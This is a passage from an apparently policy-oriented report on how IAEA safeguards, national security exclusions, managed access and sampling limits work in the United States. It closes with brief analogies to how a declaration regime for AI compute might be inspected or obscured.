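The doubt arises because DOE later revised or cancelled many of its directives. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that a first phase covered about 58 directives and that DOE had released the results by 13 August. It says 34 of them were in the laboratory's own contract but does not name any. That contract has included the safeguards order, though DOE applied only a few of the order's sections there, so the order could be among the 34. Anyone who needs to rely on the manual should first check whether it is in DOE's *Directives Library*, which holds only current directives.

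Even if the department has cancelled the manual, section 8161 still bars the laboratories from declaring sites of direct national security significance. The statutory ban would then lack the definition that kept it narrow.

### Absent from the declaration

The United States decided against listing secret sites in its declaration as closed to inspectors. Such entries could, in theory, have given a location and perhaps a general description. In its 2002 analysis, sent to the Senate with *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the State Department said the United States would supply information only on unclassified activities to which it could give the IAEA enough access, with managed access if necessary, to verify the declaration.

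An activity therefore appears in the declaration only if it is unclassified and the government has determined that inspectors could see enough of it to check the entry. An unclassified activity is excluded if protecting nearby activities would require covering or closing off so much that inspectors could confirm nothing. The declaration omits excluded activities entirely, without a blank line or code number to mark the omission.

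Leaving an activity out of the US declarations also removes most of the IAEA's chances of visiting it. According to the State Department, most kinds of complementary access apply only to places the United States has identified in those declarations. The IAEA could still ask to take environmental samples elsewhere, but the United States said it would use the exclusion to refuse any such visit that would reach protected work.

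By declaring only what inspectors can verify, the United States avoids two problems. If it declared an activity and then stopped inspectors from checking it, the IAEA would be left with a question it could not answer. A list of closed sites would also help foreign intelligence services by showing them where secret work is done and when a new site starts doing it.

The drawback of this approach is that the declaration doesn't show what was left out. The State Department told the IAEA that it expected the agency to judge questions about completeness only by whether the information on civil nuclear activities was complete, correct and internally consistent. But the declaration omits some unclassified civil work because of what is next to it. The IAEA receives an accurate account of the activities that passed the American review, but it doesn't know how many were excluded.

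### One experiment under both tests

Suppose a chemist at an Energy Department laboratory is testing equipment for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel. The tests use ordinary metals in place of radioactive ones. The work is unclassified, the government pays for it, and it involves no nuclear material, so it is a kind of fuel-cycle research that the United States is to declare under the protocol. In the next building, a team works on classified weapon parts.

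If the Energy Department is responsible for both buildings, its officials have to consider how an inspection would go. The inspectors would need to examine the apparatus closely enough to confirm what it is for. On the way they might pass windows, door signs, computer screens or a delivery for the team next door. The laboratory could cover the windows, switch off the screens, bring the inspectors in by a side entrance and keep deliveries away for the day. If these steps protect the classified work and still let the inspectors check the experiment, the site does not have direct national security significance under the manual, and the laboratory can propose it for the declaration. In 2002 the State Department gave a similar example, saying that managed access might replace exclusion for unclassified civil work at an installation that also does secret work.

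A different floor plan could reverse the answer. If the only way to the apparatus is through the hall where the team handles weapon parts, and the hall's size and layout are secret, no cover will help. The Energy Department would exclude the experiment even though the chemist's own work is still harmless.

If the classified work next door belongs to the Navy instead, managed access might work just as well as in the first version. But a Navy reviewer who applies the Defense Department's rule asks whether the experiment's nearness could give the IAEA access to the Navy's work. That possibility is easy to establish when only a wall or a yard separates them. The reviewer can exclude the experiment without working out whether covering a window would solve the problem, and must exclude it if nobody has sent the information needed to decide.

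In another version of the example, the Defense Department pays for the chemist's experiment as part of a military programme, and there is no secret work nearby. The experiment stays out of the declaration, even if the chemist publishes every result, because the department's definition of what is excluded covers places it funds for military purposes, and the department declares none of its own activities.

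The Energy and Defense Departments would both keep inspectors out of a room with exposed warhead parts, and neither would have a reason to exclude a civil experiment many miles from any military work. They differ over unclassified work that inspectors could check with a little preparation, and the weapons laboratories do a good deal of such work. The Defense Department also funds work at these laboratories and reviews the declarations that the Energy Department proposes each year, so an experiment at Los Alamos may pass the Energy Department's test and still be excluded during the military review.

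### When agencies disagree

DoD defines the national security exclusion as a unilateral right of any lead agency with security interests at stake, so one agency's objection is enough to exclude an activity, and no agency has a matching right to have it declared. The lead agencies are the Departments of State, Commerce, Energy and Defense, the NRC and the Central Intelligence Agency. The State Department's analysis is consistent with this, since it leaves decisions about exclusion and managed access solely to the affected department or agency. In the version of the example with the Navy next door, the Energy Department could not insist on declaring the experiment over the Navy's objection, at least not at this level.

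An agency that thinks an exclusion is unnecessary can still take the matter higher. Inside the Defense Department, a review group chaired by an assistant secretary handles compliance problems. For disputes with other agencies, the instruction refers officials to an older Defense Department directive on arms control agreements and to National Security Presidential Directive 57 of February 2008, on implementing the protocol. The instruction does not set out the steps itself. The under secretary of defense for policy represents the department in matters involving the State Department, other agencies or the staff of the National Security Council, the President's committee for foreign and defence policy.

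The President can overrule any of the agencies, because they carry out the protocol subject to presidential authority. But section 8161 limits the President too, so no presidential order could lawfully put a Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance into the declaration. The President could presumably direct a department to conclude that a particular site does not have that significance, and such an order is easier to defend because section 8161 does not define the term.

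A dispute during an inspection must be settled quickly, while one over a proposed declaration can wait for the next annual update. The IAEA generally has to give only 24 hours' notice of complementary access. A host team of American officials accompanies the inspectors and negotiates with them, and the team's Defense Department members must protect the department's interests. If these members expect a problem, they should first look for another way to give the IAEA what it needs. If they conclude that managed access will not work, they withhold their agreement within the team, ask for an exclusion and refer the decision to more senior officials.

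When the treaty's timetable leaves no time for a formal decision, the exclusion applies by default under the instruction until someone resolves the conflict. With a day's notice, a dispute that reaches the National Security Council's staff may well take longer to settle than the time available for the visit, so most disputes that get that far probably end with the exclusion applied by default.

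## Listing facilities, selecting them for inspection and taking them off the list

A nuclear plant that passes the American security review goes on the eligible facilities list, but the IAEA will probably never inspect it. In December 2020 the list had close to 300 entries, according to the NRC's question-and-answer page *IAEA Safeguards*. The IAEA had selected about 20 American facilities for inspection in the 40 years since the agreement took effect. By then it was inspecting only one, a plutonium store in K-Area at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Four commercial plants sent accounting reports to the IAEA, which did not regularly inspect them.

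Most of the American civil nuclear industry therefore goes uninspected because the IAEA has not selected it. The national security exclusion determines which places the IAEA can never select, but it explains little of the gap between 300 facilities and one.

### How a plant gets onto the American list

When a company applies to the NRC for a licence to build a commercial nuclear facility, the NRC nominates the planned facility for the list, according to the NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, also last updated in December 2020. If the facility passes the security review, it joins the list and the State Department sends the updated list to Congress. If Congress does not object, the department sends the list to the IAEA.

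The NRC says that every facility it currently licenses is on the list unless the government has excluded it on security grounds, so a plant can be listed without its company volunteering.

The Energy Department's own facilities form a smaller, separate part of the list. In *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, White-Horton and Lane counted 29 of them in 2017: six reactors and critical assemblies (small experimental set-ups that can sustain a chain reaction), two conversion plants, one fuel plant and 20 in a category called "other." White-Horton worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which maintains the government's database of IAEA inspections.

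### What the published list contains

The NRC publishes its part of the list, with the name, owner and status of each facility. The NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018) has 249 entries.

| Kind of facility (NRC part of the list, 2018) | Entries |
|---|---|
| Power reactors, operating or shut down | 113 |
| Power reactors under construction or planned | 12 |
| Research reactors, test reactors and critical assemblies | 30 |
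| Conversion plants | 3 |
| Fuel fabrication and processing plants | 4 |
| Enrichment plants | 1 |
| Separate storage facilities, mostly for spent fuel | 75 |
| Other, including university laboratories and isotope producers | 11 |

The total makes the offer look larger than it is. Each reactor has its own entry, and the spent-fuel store beside it usually has another, so the Palo Verde power station in Arizona appears four times. Of the 113 reactors in the first row, 14 had shut down, one of them in 1974, before the United States signed its safeguards agreement. Ten of the 12 reactors in the second row were not under construction.

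Keeping closed plants on the list is reasonable, because many still hold nuclear material. About 1,000 kilograms of core debris remain at the damaged Three Mile Island reactor, according to its entry. The NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* lists the Fort Calhoun reactor in Nebraska as operating in the 2016 edition and as shut down in the 2018 edition, so closing a plant does not by itself take it off the list. The number of entries is a poor measure of how much a state has opened to inspection, because it depends heavily on how the state divides up its sites.

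The 2018 list includes two fuel plants but leaves out parts of them. The entry for Westinghouse's plant in South Carolina omits areas associated with the TPBAR project, which concerns rods for producing tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads. The entry for Global Nuclear Fuel's plant in North Carolina omits work on developing and testing laser enrichment. The American exclusion applies to whole facilities, so the United States could arguably have kept both plants off the list. Instead it left out only the sensitive areas, as Britain's agreement expressly allows Britain to do.

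These two entries also disclose more about exclusions than the American declarations under the additional protocol, which omit excluded activities with no sign that anything is missing. Anyone who reads the list can see that the United States has withheld something at each plant, and roughly what it is.

### The weapons laboratories

None of the 249 entries is at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore or Sandia. This is weak evidence about the laboratories, because the NRC's part of the list covers facilities that need an NRC licence, and most Energy Department facilities do not. The department appears in that part of the list as the holder of only two sites, both spent-fuel stores, one with fuel from the Fort St. Vrain power station in Colorado and the other with damaged fuel from Three Mile Island.

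The 29 facilities in the department's own part are a better place to look for buildings at weapons laboratories. White-Horton and Lane mention that various national laboratories had sites among them, but they name only Oak Ridge, which had four, including a research reactor and a building for examining irradiated fuel. Their account therefore does not establish whether any weapons laboratory had a building on the list.

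The laboratories' presence in the protocol declarations does not show that they are on the eligible facilities list. The protocol also covers research without nuclear material, while the list is for places that hold such material or will hold it.

### How the IAEA chooses

According to the NRC, the IAEA typically selects an American facility for one of three reasons: the facility is involved in international commerce, safeguarding it may help the IAEA improve its work in other countries, or the US government has asked for inspections to promote one of its own non-proliferation aims. None of these reasons involves suspicion about the facility, so selection is very different from choosing targets for an audit.

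The agreement also requires the IAEA to choose facilities in a way, agreed with the United States, that takes account of the US government's duty not to discriminate between commercial firms in similar positions. If inspectors visited one company's fuel plant but not its competitor's, the first company could make the same complaint about the US offer that West Germany and Japan had made about the treaty.

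The selections of commercial plants fit this rule well, because the IAEA has treated competitors alike in the parts of the industry where it wants information and has selected no plants in the rest. The four plants that report to it are the fuel fabrication plants of Framatome, Westinghouse and Global Nuclear Fuel, and Urenco's enrichment plant in New Mexico. The 2018 list included no other enrichment plant, and its only other fuel fabrication plant, General Atomics in San Diego, was being dismantled. None of the more than 100 power reactors was under selection.

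Before it selects a facility, the IAEA discusses the choice with the US government and usually receives some preliminary information, so that it can check that the selection would achieve its purpose. After selection, several deadlines and tasks follow:

- Within 45 days, the United States must supply design information on the facility. The operator and the NRC fill in a questionnaire for this, which must not contain classified information. Agencies decide case by case how to provide commercially sensitive details that the IAEA needs.
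- Within 30 days after the end of the month of selection, the United States must submit an initial inventory of the nuclear material there. Regular accounting reports follow.
- The facility must also supply information about its site under the additional protocol.

The IAEA may ask to visit the facility to clarify or verify the information it has received. If it has selected the facility for inspections, it proposes safeguards similar to those it uses at comparable plants abroad and discusses the details with the government and the operator. Inspectors work under temporary arrangements while technicians install and test the equipment. Finally, the IAEA and the government sign a facility attachment, which sets out the permanent arrangements for that plant.

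### Reporting without regular inspection

A plant selected only for reporting must complete the paperwork but does not undergo routine inspections. The legal basis is a protocol to the safeguards agreement that took effect with the agreement in 1980 and is separate from the later additional protocol. The NRC says these reports improve the IAEA's knowledge of nuclear material exported from the United States.

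When an American plant ships fuel to a power station in a state without nuclear weapons, the receiving state must account for that fuel to the IAEA. If the American plant also reports what it sent, the IAEA can compare the two figures and more easily notice a shortfall at the receiving end. The American figures are useful even though nobody is checking whether the United States has diverted anything, and collecting them costs the IAEA far less than stationing inspectors or cameras at the plant.

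In *IAEA Safeguards at United States Commercial Nuclear Facilities and Locations*, the NRC analyst David Hanks dates the selection of the three fuel plants to about the 1980s. Each plant's attachment was negotiated separately, so the terms were inconsistent, and revising them later took considerable effort.

Reporting-only selection may also explain a conflict between two American accounts. The NRC says the IAEA has not selected any NRC-licensed facility for inspection since 2010, but White-Horton and Lane record IAEA inspections at Urenco's plant in 2014 and 2015. The plant is one of the four selected only for reporting, and the IAEA may visit such a plant to verify its design information. Those inspections were probably such visits, which would make both statements true.

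### Where the inspectors have gone

IAEA inspectors first came to the United States in 1962, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, to test their procedures at three research reactors and a power reactor. Inspections under the present agreement began in 1981. White-Horton and Lane count 209 through 1990, at six nuclear power stations, six fuel plants, a storage site and a gas centrifuge enrichment plant. Most took place at the kinds of plant that competed with German and Japanese industry, so the inspections in that decade roughly matched the original promise.

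The pattern changed in 1994, when the Energy Department began to offer the IAEA access to plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the United States had declared surplus to its defence needs. The first such material was in storage vaults at Hanford in Washington state, Rocky Flats in Colorado, the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge and a naval fuel plant in Virginia run by BWXT. By 2017, according to White-Horton and Lane, the IAEA had carried out more than 600 inspections at five facilities that held such material.

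The source gives the total number of inspections since 1981 as "over 700" in one place and between 700 and 1,000 in another, and its subtotals add up to more than 800. By those figures, roughly three-quarters of all inspections under the agreement took place at a handful of stores and plants with surplus weapons material. The commercial plants that the 1967 offer was meant to open to inspection received most of their inspections in the first decade.

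K-Area is the last of the surplus stores still under inspection. It received plutonium from Rocky Flats, with the final shipment on 2 December 2002, and later from Hanford. The IAEA inspects it about once a month. K-Area is an example of a facility selected at the American government's request, since the Energy Department started the programme to show that it was taking material out of military use.

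A site that does military work can still be partly open to inspectors. Y-12 and the BWXT plant both did defence work, yet the United States put particular vaults there on the list and let the IAEA inspect them. The agreement excludes facilities "associated with" security activities, but the government could define the facility as a single vault, separate from the rest of the site. A government can therefore open part of a secret site under the agreement, or keep it closed by defining the facility more broadly.

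K-Area was probably still the only inspected facility in 2022. The IAEA's annual report that year listed one American facility under safeguards, classed as a separate storage site.

The United States has also accepted IAEA safeguards in its Caribbean territories, under an agreement separate from the voluntary offer. The territories fall within the zone of a treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, and the agreement has applied there since 1989. In 2017, White-Horton and Lane expected about 25 holders of nuclear material in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands to start reporting under revised rules and to admit inspectors to declared locations. Those rules took effect in 2018, according to Hanks.

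### What the other four states have under safeguards

The IAEA selects very few facilities in the other nuclear-weapon states too. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) summarises the IAEA's list of facilities that were under safeguards or held safeguarded material in 2022. The list includes about ten facilities across the five nuclear-weapon states combined.

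| State | Under IAEA safeguards in 2022 | What the state has offered |
|---|---|---|
| China | A power reactor and an enrichment plant | 30 facilities, by the government's count in 2026 |
| France | A fuel fabrication plant, a reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant | Material that France designates |
| Russia | A separate storage facility | Some peaceful facilities; the 1985 agreement mentions power stations and research reactors |
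| United Kingdom | An enrichment plant and two separate storage facilities | All civil facilities, subject to exclusions for national security |
| United States | A separate storage facility | Close to 300 facilities (December 2020) |

The number of facilities a state offers has almost no connection with how many the IAEA inspects. The United States had the longest list but only one facility under safeguards, while France, which reserves the right to designate whichever facilities it chooses, had three. In Russia, the IAEA applied safeguards at a storage facility but at none of the power stations or research reactors that the Soviet Union offered in 1985.

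Almost all the selected facilities enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel, make fuel or store nuclear material, and only one is a reactor. Under the American agreement, the IAEA is to concentrate on stages of the fuel cycle where material could readily be made into weapons, and the selections elsewhere follow much the same pattern. The IAEA can also learn the most for its work in other countries from enrichment and reprocessing plants, because few states have them.

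France and Britain report wider safeguards coverage than these selections suggest. In a national report to the treaty's review conference, France said that Euratom inspects all French facilities holding civil nuclear material, whether or not the IAEA has selected them. Britain reported that all its enrichment and reprocessing had been under international safeguards. But Britain has left Euratom, so it no longer has a second set of international inspectors alongside the IAEA's.

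Outsiders cannot easily compare how much the IAEA inspects each country. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace, the agency does not publish the number of inspections it conducts in nuclear-weapon states. The inspection counts for the United States come from American officials and contractors.

Many states without nuclear weapons remain dissatisfied. At a treaty meeting in 2023, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, again demanded that the nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Adding facilities to the lists would do little to satisfy that demand, because the IAEA would still have to select them and pay to inspect them.

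### Taking a facility off the list

A state that has offered a facility can later remove it from the list. Article 34 of the US safeguards agreement lets the United States notify the IAEA of a removal at any time. The article does not require a reason or give the IAEA a right to refuse.

The removal procedure is shortest for a facility the IAEA has not selected for inspection. The United States names the facility and the date of removal, and the facility leaves the list on that date. Since no safeguarded material is involved, the IAEA loses only the chance to select the facility later.

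To remove a selected facility, the United States must provide more information. It must normally tell the IAEA in advance which facility it is removing, when, and the amount and composition of the nuclear material inside. On the stated date, the facility leaves the list and safeguards on the material end. The article sets no minimum notice period, so one day's notice would seem to be enough.

The United States may remove a selected facility from the list without advance notice in "exceptional circumstances," which Article 34 does not define. The most likely reason is a sudden military need for the facility or its contents, but the wording would also cover other emergencies. Inspectors could therefore arrive for a routine visit and learn that the agreement no longer covers the facility.

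The removals on record are much less dramatic. White-Horton and Lane describe four, all at the sites that held surplus weapons material:

- Rocky Flats left the list after its plutonium had gone to K-Area and the site had closed.
- The BWXT plant left after workers finished diluting 50 tonnes of highly enriched uranium on 15 June 2006.
- Hanford had its last inspection in September 2007, after which the IAEA deselected it in 2009 and the United States removed it in 2010. Its plutonium also went to K-Area.
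- Y-12 had its last inspection in April 2009. The IAEA deselected it that year, and the United States removed it in 2010.

The IAEA ended its selection of the facilities at Hanford and Y-12 before the United States took them off the list, so the simpler procedure for unselected facilities would have been enough. The plutonium from Rocky Flats and Hanford went to another store that the IAEA inspects. White-Horton and Lane do not say where the uranium at Y-12 went, but they report nothing to suggest that the United States took any of the four sites off the list to get material back for weapons.

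The four orderly removals show that the list can work as a record of facilities worth inspecting, with a facility leaving once its safeguarded material has gone. They do not show how the United States would behave in a crisis, because in each case where the outcome is known, the government had already decided that it did not need the material for defence and so had little reason to use its stronger rights.

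Britain's tighter rule allows deletions only for national security reasons, so the government could not remove a plant because its owner found inspections inconvenient. The rule would still allow the most important kind of removal, when a state wants the material for its weapons programme.

### Withdrawing nuclear material

The United States can also remove some of the material from a facility that stays under safeguards. Article 12 requires it to notify the IAEA before moving material from a selected facility to an American destination that is not on the eligible facilities list. Safeguards on that material end when it leaves the selected facility. Again, the article does not require the United States to give a reason or get the IAEA's agreement.

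Safeguards ordinarily end under Article 11, which requires the IAEA to determine that the material has been used up or diluted until it is useless for any nuclear purpose relevant to safeguards. A withdrawal under Article 12 requires no such finding, and the material may still be as useful for weapons as it was when it came under safeguards.

Suppose the United States wanted 100 kilograms of plutonium for new warheads from a store selected for inspection. It could give notice under Article 12 and ship the plutonium to a weapons plant, while inspectors kept checking the rest. It could also remove the entire store from the list under Article 34, but this would end inspection of everything else inside. Either option would comply with the agreement. If the United States shipped the plutonium without notice, it would breach the agreement, and inspectors would find a shortfall in the accounts.

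The formal objective of American safeguards is therefore to detect in good time any withdrawal of a significant quantity of material "other than in accordance with the terms" of the agreement. Inspectors in the United States are looking for unannounced withdrawals, whereas at a plant in Germany or Japan they would be looking for diversion to weapons, which is forbidden even if the state gives notice. If an AI declaration regime required only notice to withdraw a computer for use on a classified network, its inspectors would likewise be looking only for unannounced withdrawals.

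Article 22 limits how much material the United States can withdraw from safeguards. When the agreement took effect, the United States and the IAEA suspended safeguards under their earlier agreements, which covered particular material and facilities. The article requires the material under the present agreement to remain at least equivalent, in amount and composition, to what the earlier agreements would have covered. The United States could still withdraw any particular batch if enough comparable material stayed under safeguards, so the article does not guarantee that a given batch stays in civil use.

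Public statements about actual withdrawals are brief. For 2022, as quoted by Hiroshima for Global Peace, the IAEA concluded that nuclear material in selected facilities in the five states had stayed in peaceful activities or been withdrawn as the agreements allow. It reported no such withdrawals from selected facilities in Britain, France or Russia. The omission of China and the United States implies that at least one of them withdrew material that year, but the statement does not give the quantity, destination or reason.

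A withdrawal of this kind can be unrelated to weapons. Article 12 applies to any American destination that is not on the list, so a shipment to an unlisted waste site could count. But readers of the IAEA's statement cannot tell such a shipment from one to a warhead plant, because both would be withdrawals "as provided for in the agreements." The IAEA used the same wording for all five states in its conclusion for 2024.

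## Admitting inspectors to sites that also do secret work

At a storage site such as K-Area, inspectors return to the same vault to check familiar material. Complementary access under the additional protocol is less predictable. With a day's notice, the IAEA can ask to see a research building it has never visited, next to one its inspectors may not enter. The United States and the IAEA have agreed on ways to protect secrets during such a visit, and Congress has added further restrictions.

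### One visit from request to report

In the earlier example, a chemist tests reprocessing equipment with ordinary metals next door to a team working on classified weapon parts. The Energy Department has decided that managed access can protect the team's work, so the United States has declared the experiment. Suppose a country without nuclear weapons then reports selling the laboratory a machine for chopping up spent fuel, which the American declaration does not mention.

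According to the State Department's 2002 analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the IAEA may visit a declared research location of this kind only to resolve a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it. The United States has also told the IAEA that it expects requests for visits that would improve safeguards in states without nuclear weapons. A visit about the missing machine might qualify, because the IAEA would want to know whether the exporting country's reports are reliable.

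The IAEA must normally give the United States a chance to explain before requesting access. A letter might be enough if, for example, the machine is still in its crate in a warehouse. The IAEA may request access without first seeking an explanation if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but the United States has said it foresees no need for this on its territory.

If it doesn't, the IAEA sends a written request at least 24 hours ahead, explaining why it wants access and what the inspectors will do. Notice can be as short as two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, when inspectors are already at a site for an inspection or a design check and want to see another place there. The NRC's *Additional Protocol* page limits "site" to facilities that have sent the IAEA a design questionnaire, which they do after being selected. The chemist's building has never been selected, so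 the laboratory gets at least 24 hours' notice.

The government must forward the request in writing to the location's operator as soon as it can. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access* requires this notice to give the purpose of the visit, the basis for choosing the location, the planned activities, the expected start and length, and the inspectors' names and titles. The visit takes place during normal working hours unless the United States agrees otherwise.

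The agency responsible for a location organises the visit, so the Energy Department would do it here and the NRC at a plant it licenses. Government staff must stay with the inspectors at all times. The U.S. Code's *Requirement for authority to conduct complementary access* limits the number of American representatives and bars employees of the environmental, mine safety and workplace safety agencies from visits to privately owned or operated locations. Congress presumably did not want companies to fear that a treaty visit would turn into a regulatory one.

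Inspectors at a research location may look around, use radiation detectors and examine relevant production and shipping records. The model protocol also lets them take environmental samples, but American law nearly always prevents this. They are not allowed to examine data on research, prices, personnel or patents unless the protocol requires it. The inspectors could therefore examine the chopping machine and its shipping papers but would probably not see the chemist's results.

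The escorts may not delay the inspectors or get in their way, but the United States can still limit the visit through managed access or stop part of it under the national security exclusion.

Afterwards, the IAEA must tell the United States, within set time limits, what its inspectors did, what they found about the question and what it concludes. The U.S. Code requires the President to notify Congress of these reports. For inspections at K-Area, the site also writes its own report, which records the hours everyone involved worked. White-Horton and Lane explain that Oak Ridge collects these site reports and produces an annual report.

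### What the laboratory may hide

The United States and the IAEA agreed on a list of managed access measures when they concluded the protocol. The list doesn't explain the measures, but the likely purpose of each is fairly clear.

| Agreed measure | What it protects | What an inspector can still establish |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | Written plans, results and project names | What equipment is in the room and whether it fits the declaration |
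| Covering sensitive displays, stores and equipment | The shape, design and markings of secret items | That something is there and roughly how big it is; what the uncovered equipment is for |
| Covering computers and electronic systems | The type of machine and how staff have set it up | What the equipment beside the computer does |
| Logging off computers and switching off data displays | Files, live readings and the names of running programs | How the equipment is laid out, but not its current readings |
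| Limiting instruments and environmental samples to the purpose of the visit | The composition of secret materials and traces of other work | The answer to the question that prompted the visit, if the permitted measurements are enough |
| Admitting only individual inspectors to certain areas, in exceptional cases | Details that a larger group would be more likely to notice | What one person can see, without a colleague to confirm it |

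The laboratory could clear the desks, log off the computers and cover everything belonging to the weapons team, and an IAEA inspector could still read the serial number on the chopping machine and compare it with the exporter's papers. However, the inspector could not tell whether a covered object was a weapon part or a second, undeclared chopping machine. That matters little in the United States, because the government is entitled to have undeclared nuclear equipment.

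Officials choose the measures case by case and may use ones that aren't on the list. They don't have to tell the IAEA in advance where they expect to use managed access, so inspectors may not learn how much they can see until they arrive.

### Samples that Congress does not want taken

A cover does little to stop environmental sampling from revealing secret work. An inspector typically wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory then looks for uranium or plutonium particles in the dust and measures their composition. The particles can reveal what people handled in a building years earlier, even after all the equipment has gone. This is probably why the State Department told the Senate in 2002 that the United States would refuse sampling at specific locations within both former and current weapons production sites.

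Congress went much further in 2006. Section 8153 of the U.S. Code forbids the IAEA from taking samples under Article 5 of the protocol at any specific location in the United States, including an ordinary university, unless the President makes three findings and reports them to Congress:

- The sampling is necessary to make the IAEA better at detecting undeclared nuclear activities in a state without nuclear weapons.
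- It will not give the IAEA access to locations, activities or information of direct national security significance.
- The United States has had enough opportunity to consult the IAEA about the request, or has itself asked for the sampling.

Section 8152 sets the same conditions for wide-area sampling, which also needs procedures approved by the IAEA's board. Nobody had submitted any such procedures to the board when the State Department wrote its analysis.

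The protocol allows sampling unless the United States objects, but these sections of the statute forbid it unless the President approves. A President could hardly make and report the three findings within 24 hours, so inspectors are unlikely to take samples on a short-notice visit unless the two sides have arranged the sampling well beforehand.

Under Section 8154, sampling also does not count as necessary if it would help only by setting a good example or building political support for sampling elsewhere. This restriction is strange, because the United States accepted the protocol largely to set an example. To qualify, sampling would have to improve the IAEA's methods directly, perhaps by supplying dust from a known American process for comparison with samples from a similar plant abroad.

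In the chemist's building, a sample could help confirm that the tests use only ordinary metals. Without one, the inspectors would have to rely on what they could see and on radiation detectors, which the laboratory may also restrict because of the weapon parts next door.

### Choosing and checking the inspectors

The United States decides which IAEA inspectors it will accept long before any visit. It has three months to reject an inspector after the agency's board approves them, and it can withdraw its acceptance later. Before each inspection at K-Area, Oak Ridge staff confirm that the United States has accepted the inspector and that the background checks are up to date.

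Section 8162 of the U.S. Code bars nationals of countries that the Secretary of State has designated as supporters of international terrorism from entering the United States to carry out inspections under the protocol and related safeguards agreements. A country's spying on American laboratories does not trigger the ban, so the government has to use its right of rejection against any other inspector it distrusts.

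This screening matters because escorts can do little once an inspector has seen something. Inspectors have a right to communicate officially with IAEA headquarters without interference, including by satellite. The IAEA must protect confidential information, but the laboratory relies mostly on what its staff hide before the inspectors arrive.

Section 8162 also requires the President to have vulnerability and counterintelligence assessments carried out at least every five years, to make sure secrets remain protected at every place open to inspection under the protocol. Five years is a long gap for a busy laboratory, because a cover that was good enough at the last assessment may no longer be enough if inspectors bring better instruments or the laboratory moves secret work closer to their route.

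### Drawings that stay in the country

At selected facilities, the United States can also use its right under the older agreement to keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, but it must keep the documents available in case inspectors need to examine them again.

Letting inspectors read a drawing only at the site, unlike covering equipment, gives them access to the sensitive information. They can compare the drawing with the actual pipes and walls. Because no copy goes to Vienna, other IAEA analysts cannot study the drawing there, and the United States avoids having a copy in a foreign archive. The United States still has to trust the inspector who read the original.

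An American regulation allows inspectors to see some classified information, though the 2006 statute gives no permission for this. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency* requires a company regulated by the NRC to show an authorised IAEA representative any classified "National Security Information" relevant to the visit, once the NRC has approved the disclosure in writing. It does not cover Restricted Data, so it would be of little use for the most sensitive work at a weapons laboratory.

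### A thin record of real visits

The IAEA made no complementary access visits in the United States or the other four nuclear-weapon states in 2019, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020). It made 33 in Iran that year and three in Kyrgyzstan, which had no nuclear facilities under safeguards. The United States sent the IAEA 26 declarations under its protocol that year, so the IAEA had many American entries it could have asked about.

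Inspections under the older agreement were also rare. The IAEA carried out four in the United States in 2019, all at the single selected facility, and they took 11 person-days in total. Four a year is well below the monthly schedule that White-Horton and Lane described for K-Area two years earlier.

A single year does not show how often the IAEA has used complementary access in the United States since the protocol took effect in January 2009. The report is marked as restricted, although a copy is online, and too little is public about other years to give a total or list the places visited. There may have been visits in those years, but a count of zero in 2019 fits the limited purpose of the American protocol.

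Most public information about preparing for these visits comes from rehearsals. *Results of the U.S.-only Field Trial at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (Rosine and Kovacic, 2004) describes a simulated visit concerning fuel-cycle research. The Energy Department wanted to find weaknesses in its preparations before real inspectors arrived. The exercise also helped settle who in the government would be in charge and how the agencies would communicate during a visit.

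In 2008, specialists from Brookhaven and Los Alamos who trained IAEA inspectors designed a course to prepare Department of Energy laboratories, according to *Training program to prepare the U.S. DOE laboratories*. A team from Brookhaven and Los Alamos also used open sources to study laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore, and then prepared mock inspections.

Idaho National Laboratory, the department's main centre for nuclear energy research, held a mock visit too. *Lessons Learned at the Idaho National Laboratory for the Entry into Force* reports that the training helped but did not anticipate every problem. Staff struggled to apply general principles to particular activities. Most of Idaho's research concerned the nuclear fuel cycle, and the national security exclusion did not cover most of it, so the laboratory had a lot to declare. A weapons laboratory has more to hide, so Idaho's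 experience is probably a better guide to the paperwork there than to covering equipment.

IAEA inspectors have also practised in the United States. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab Training Course 'Most Important' for IAEA Inspectors* describes an exercise in which 12 inspectors searched the laboratory for signs of a secret weapons programme, with the site standing in for a fictitious country called Freedonia. The exercise trained them for work in other countries and did not verify anything about Brookhaven.

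Rehearsals can show whether a laboratory is able to clear its desks and cover its equipment within a day. They are much weaker evidence that managed access keeps secrets from a skilled observer, or that the IAEA would be satisfied with what it could still see at a weapons laboratory. An AI declaration regime that copied these measures would have very little public evidence of how they work in practice.

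### When the computer is what inspectors came to see

Two of the six agreed measures specifically hide computers or what is on them. These measures hinder a nuclear inspector very little. In the chemist's laboratory, the computer records temperatures and flows, while the inspectors want to know what the chopping machine is and whether anyone has used it on spent fuel. They can find out most of this with the computer logged off and covered.

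The same two measures would hide what an inspector of AI compute came to check. A cover over a rack hides the type and number of chips, which determine how much computing the rack can do. Logging off hides what the machine is running and the records of what it ran before. The American rule that keeps research data out of a visit could also cover the files from a training run, and a limit on instruments could prevent inspectors from measuring the machines' electricity use.

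The inspector could still count the covered racks, estimate their size and perhaps look at the cooling equipment and power supply. This might give a rough upper limit on the laboratory's computing capacity, but it would not show whether the machines were simulating warheads or training an AI model.

The notice period would also matter more for AI compute than for nuclear material, because uranium dust can stay in a building for years, while operators with a day's warning could stop a training run and probably delete or move many of the files.

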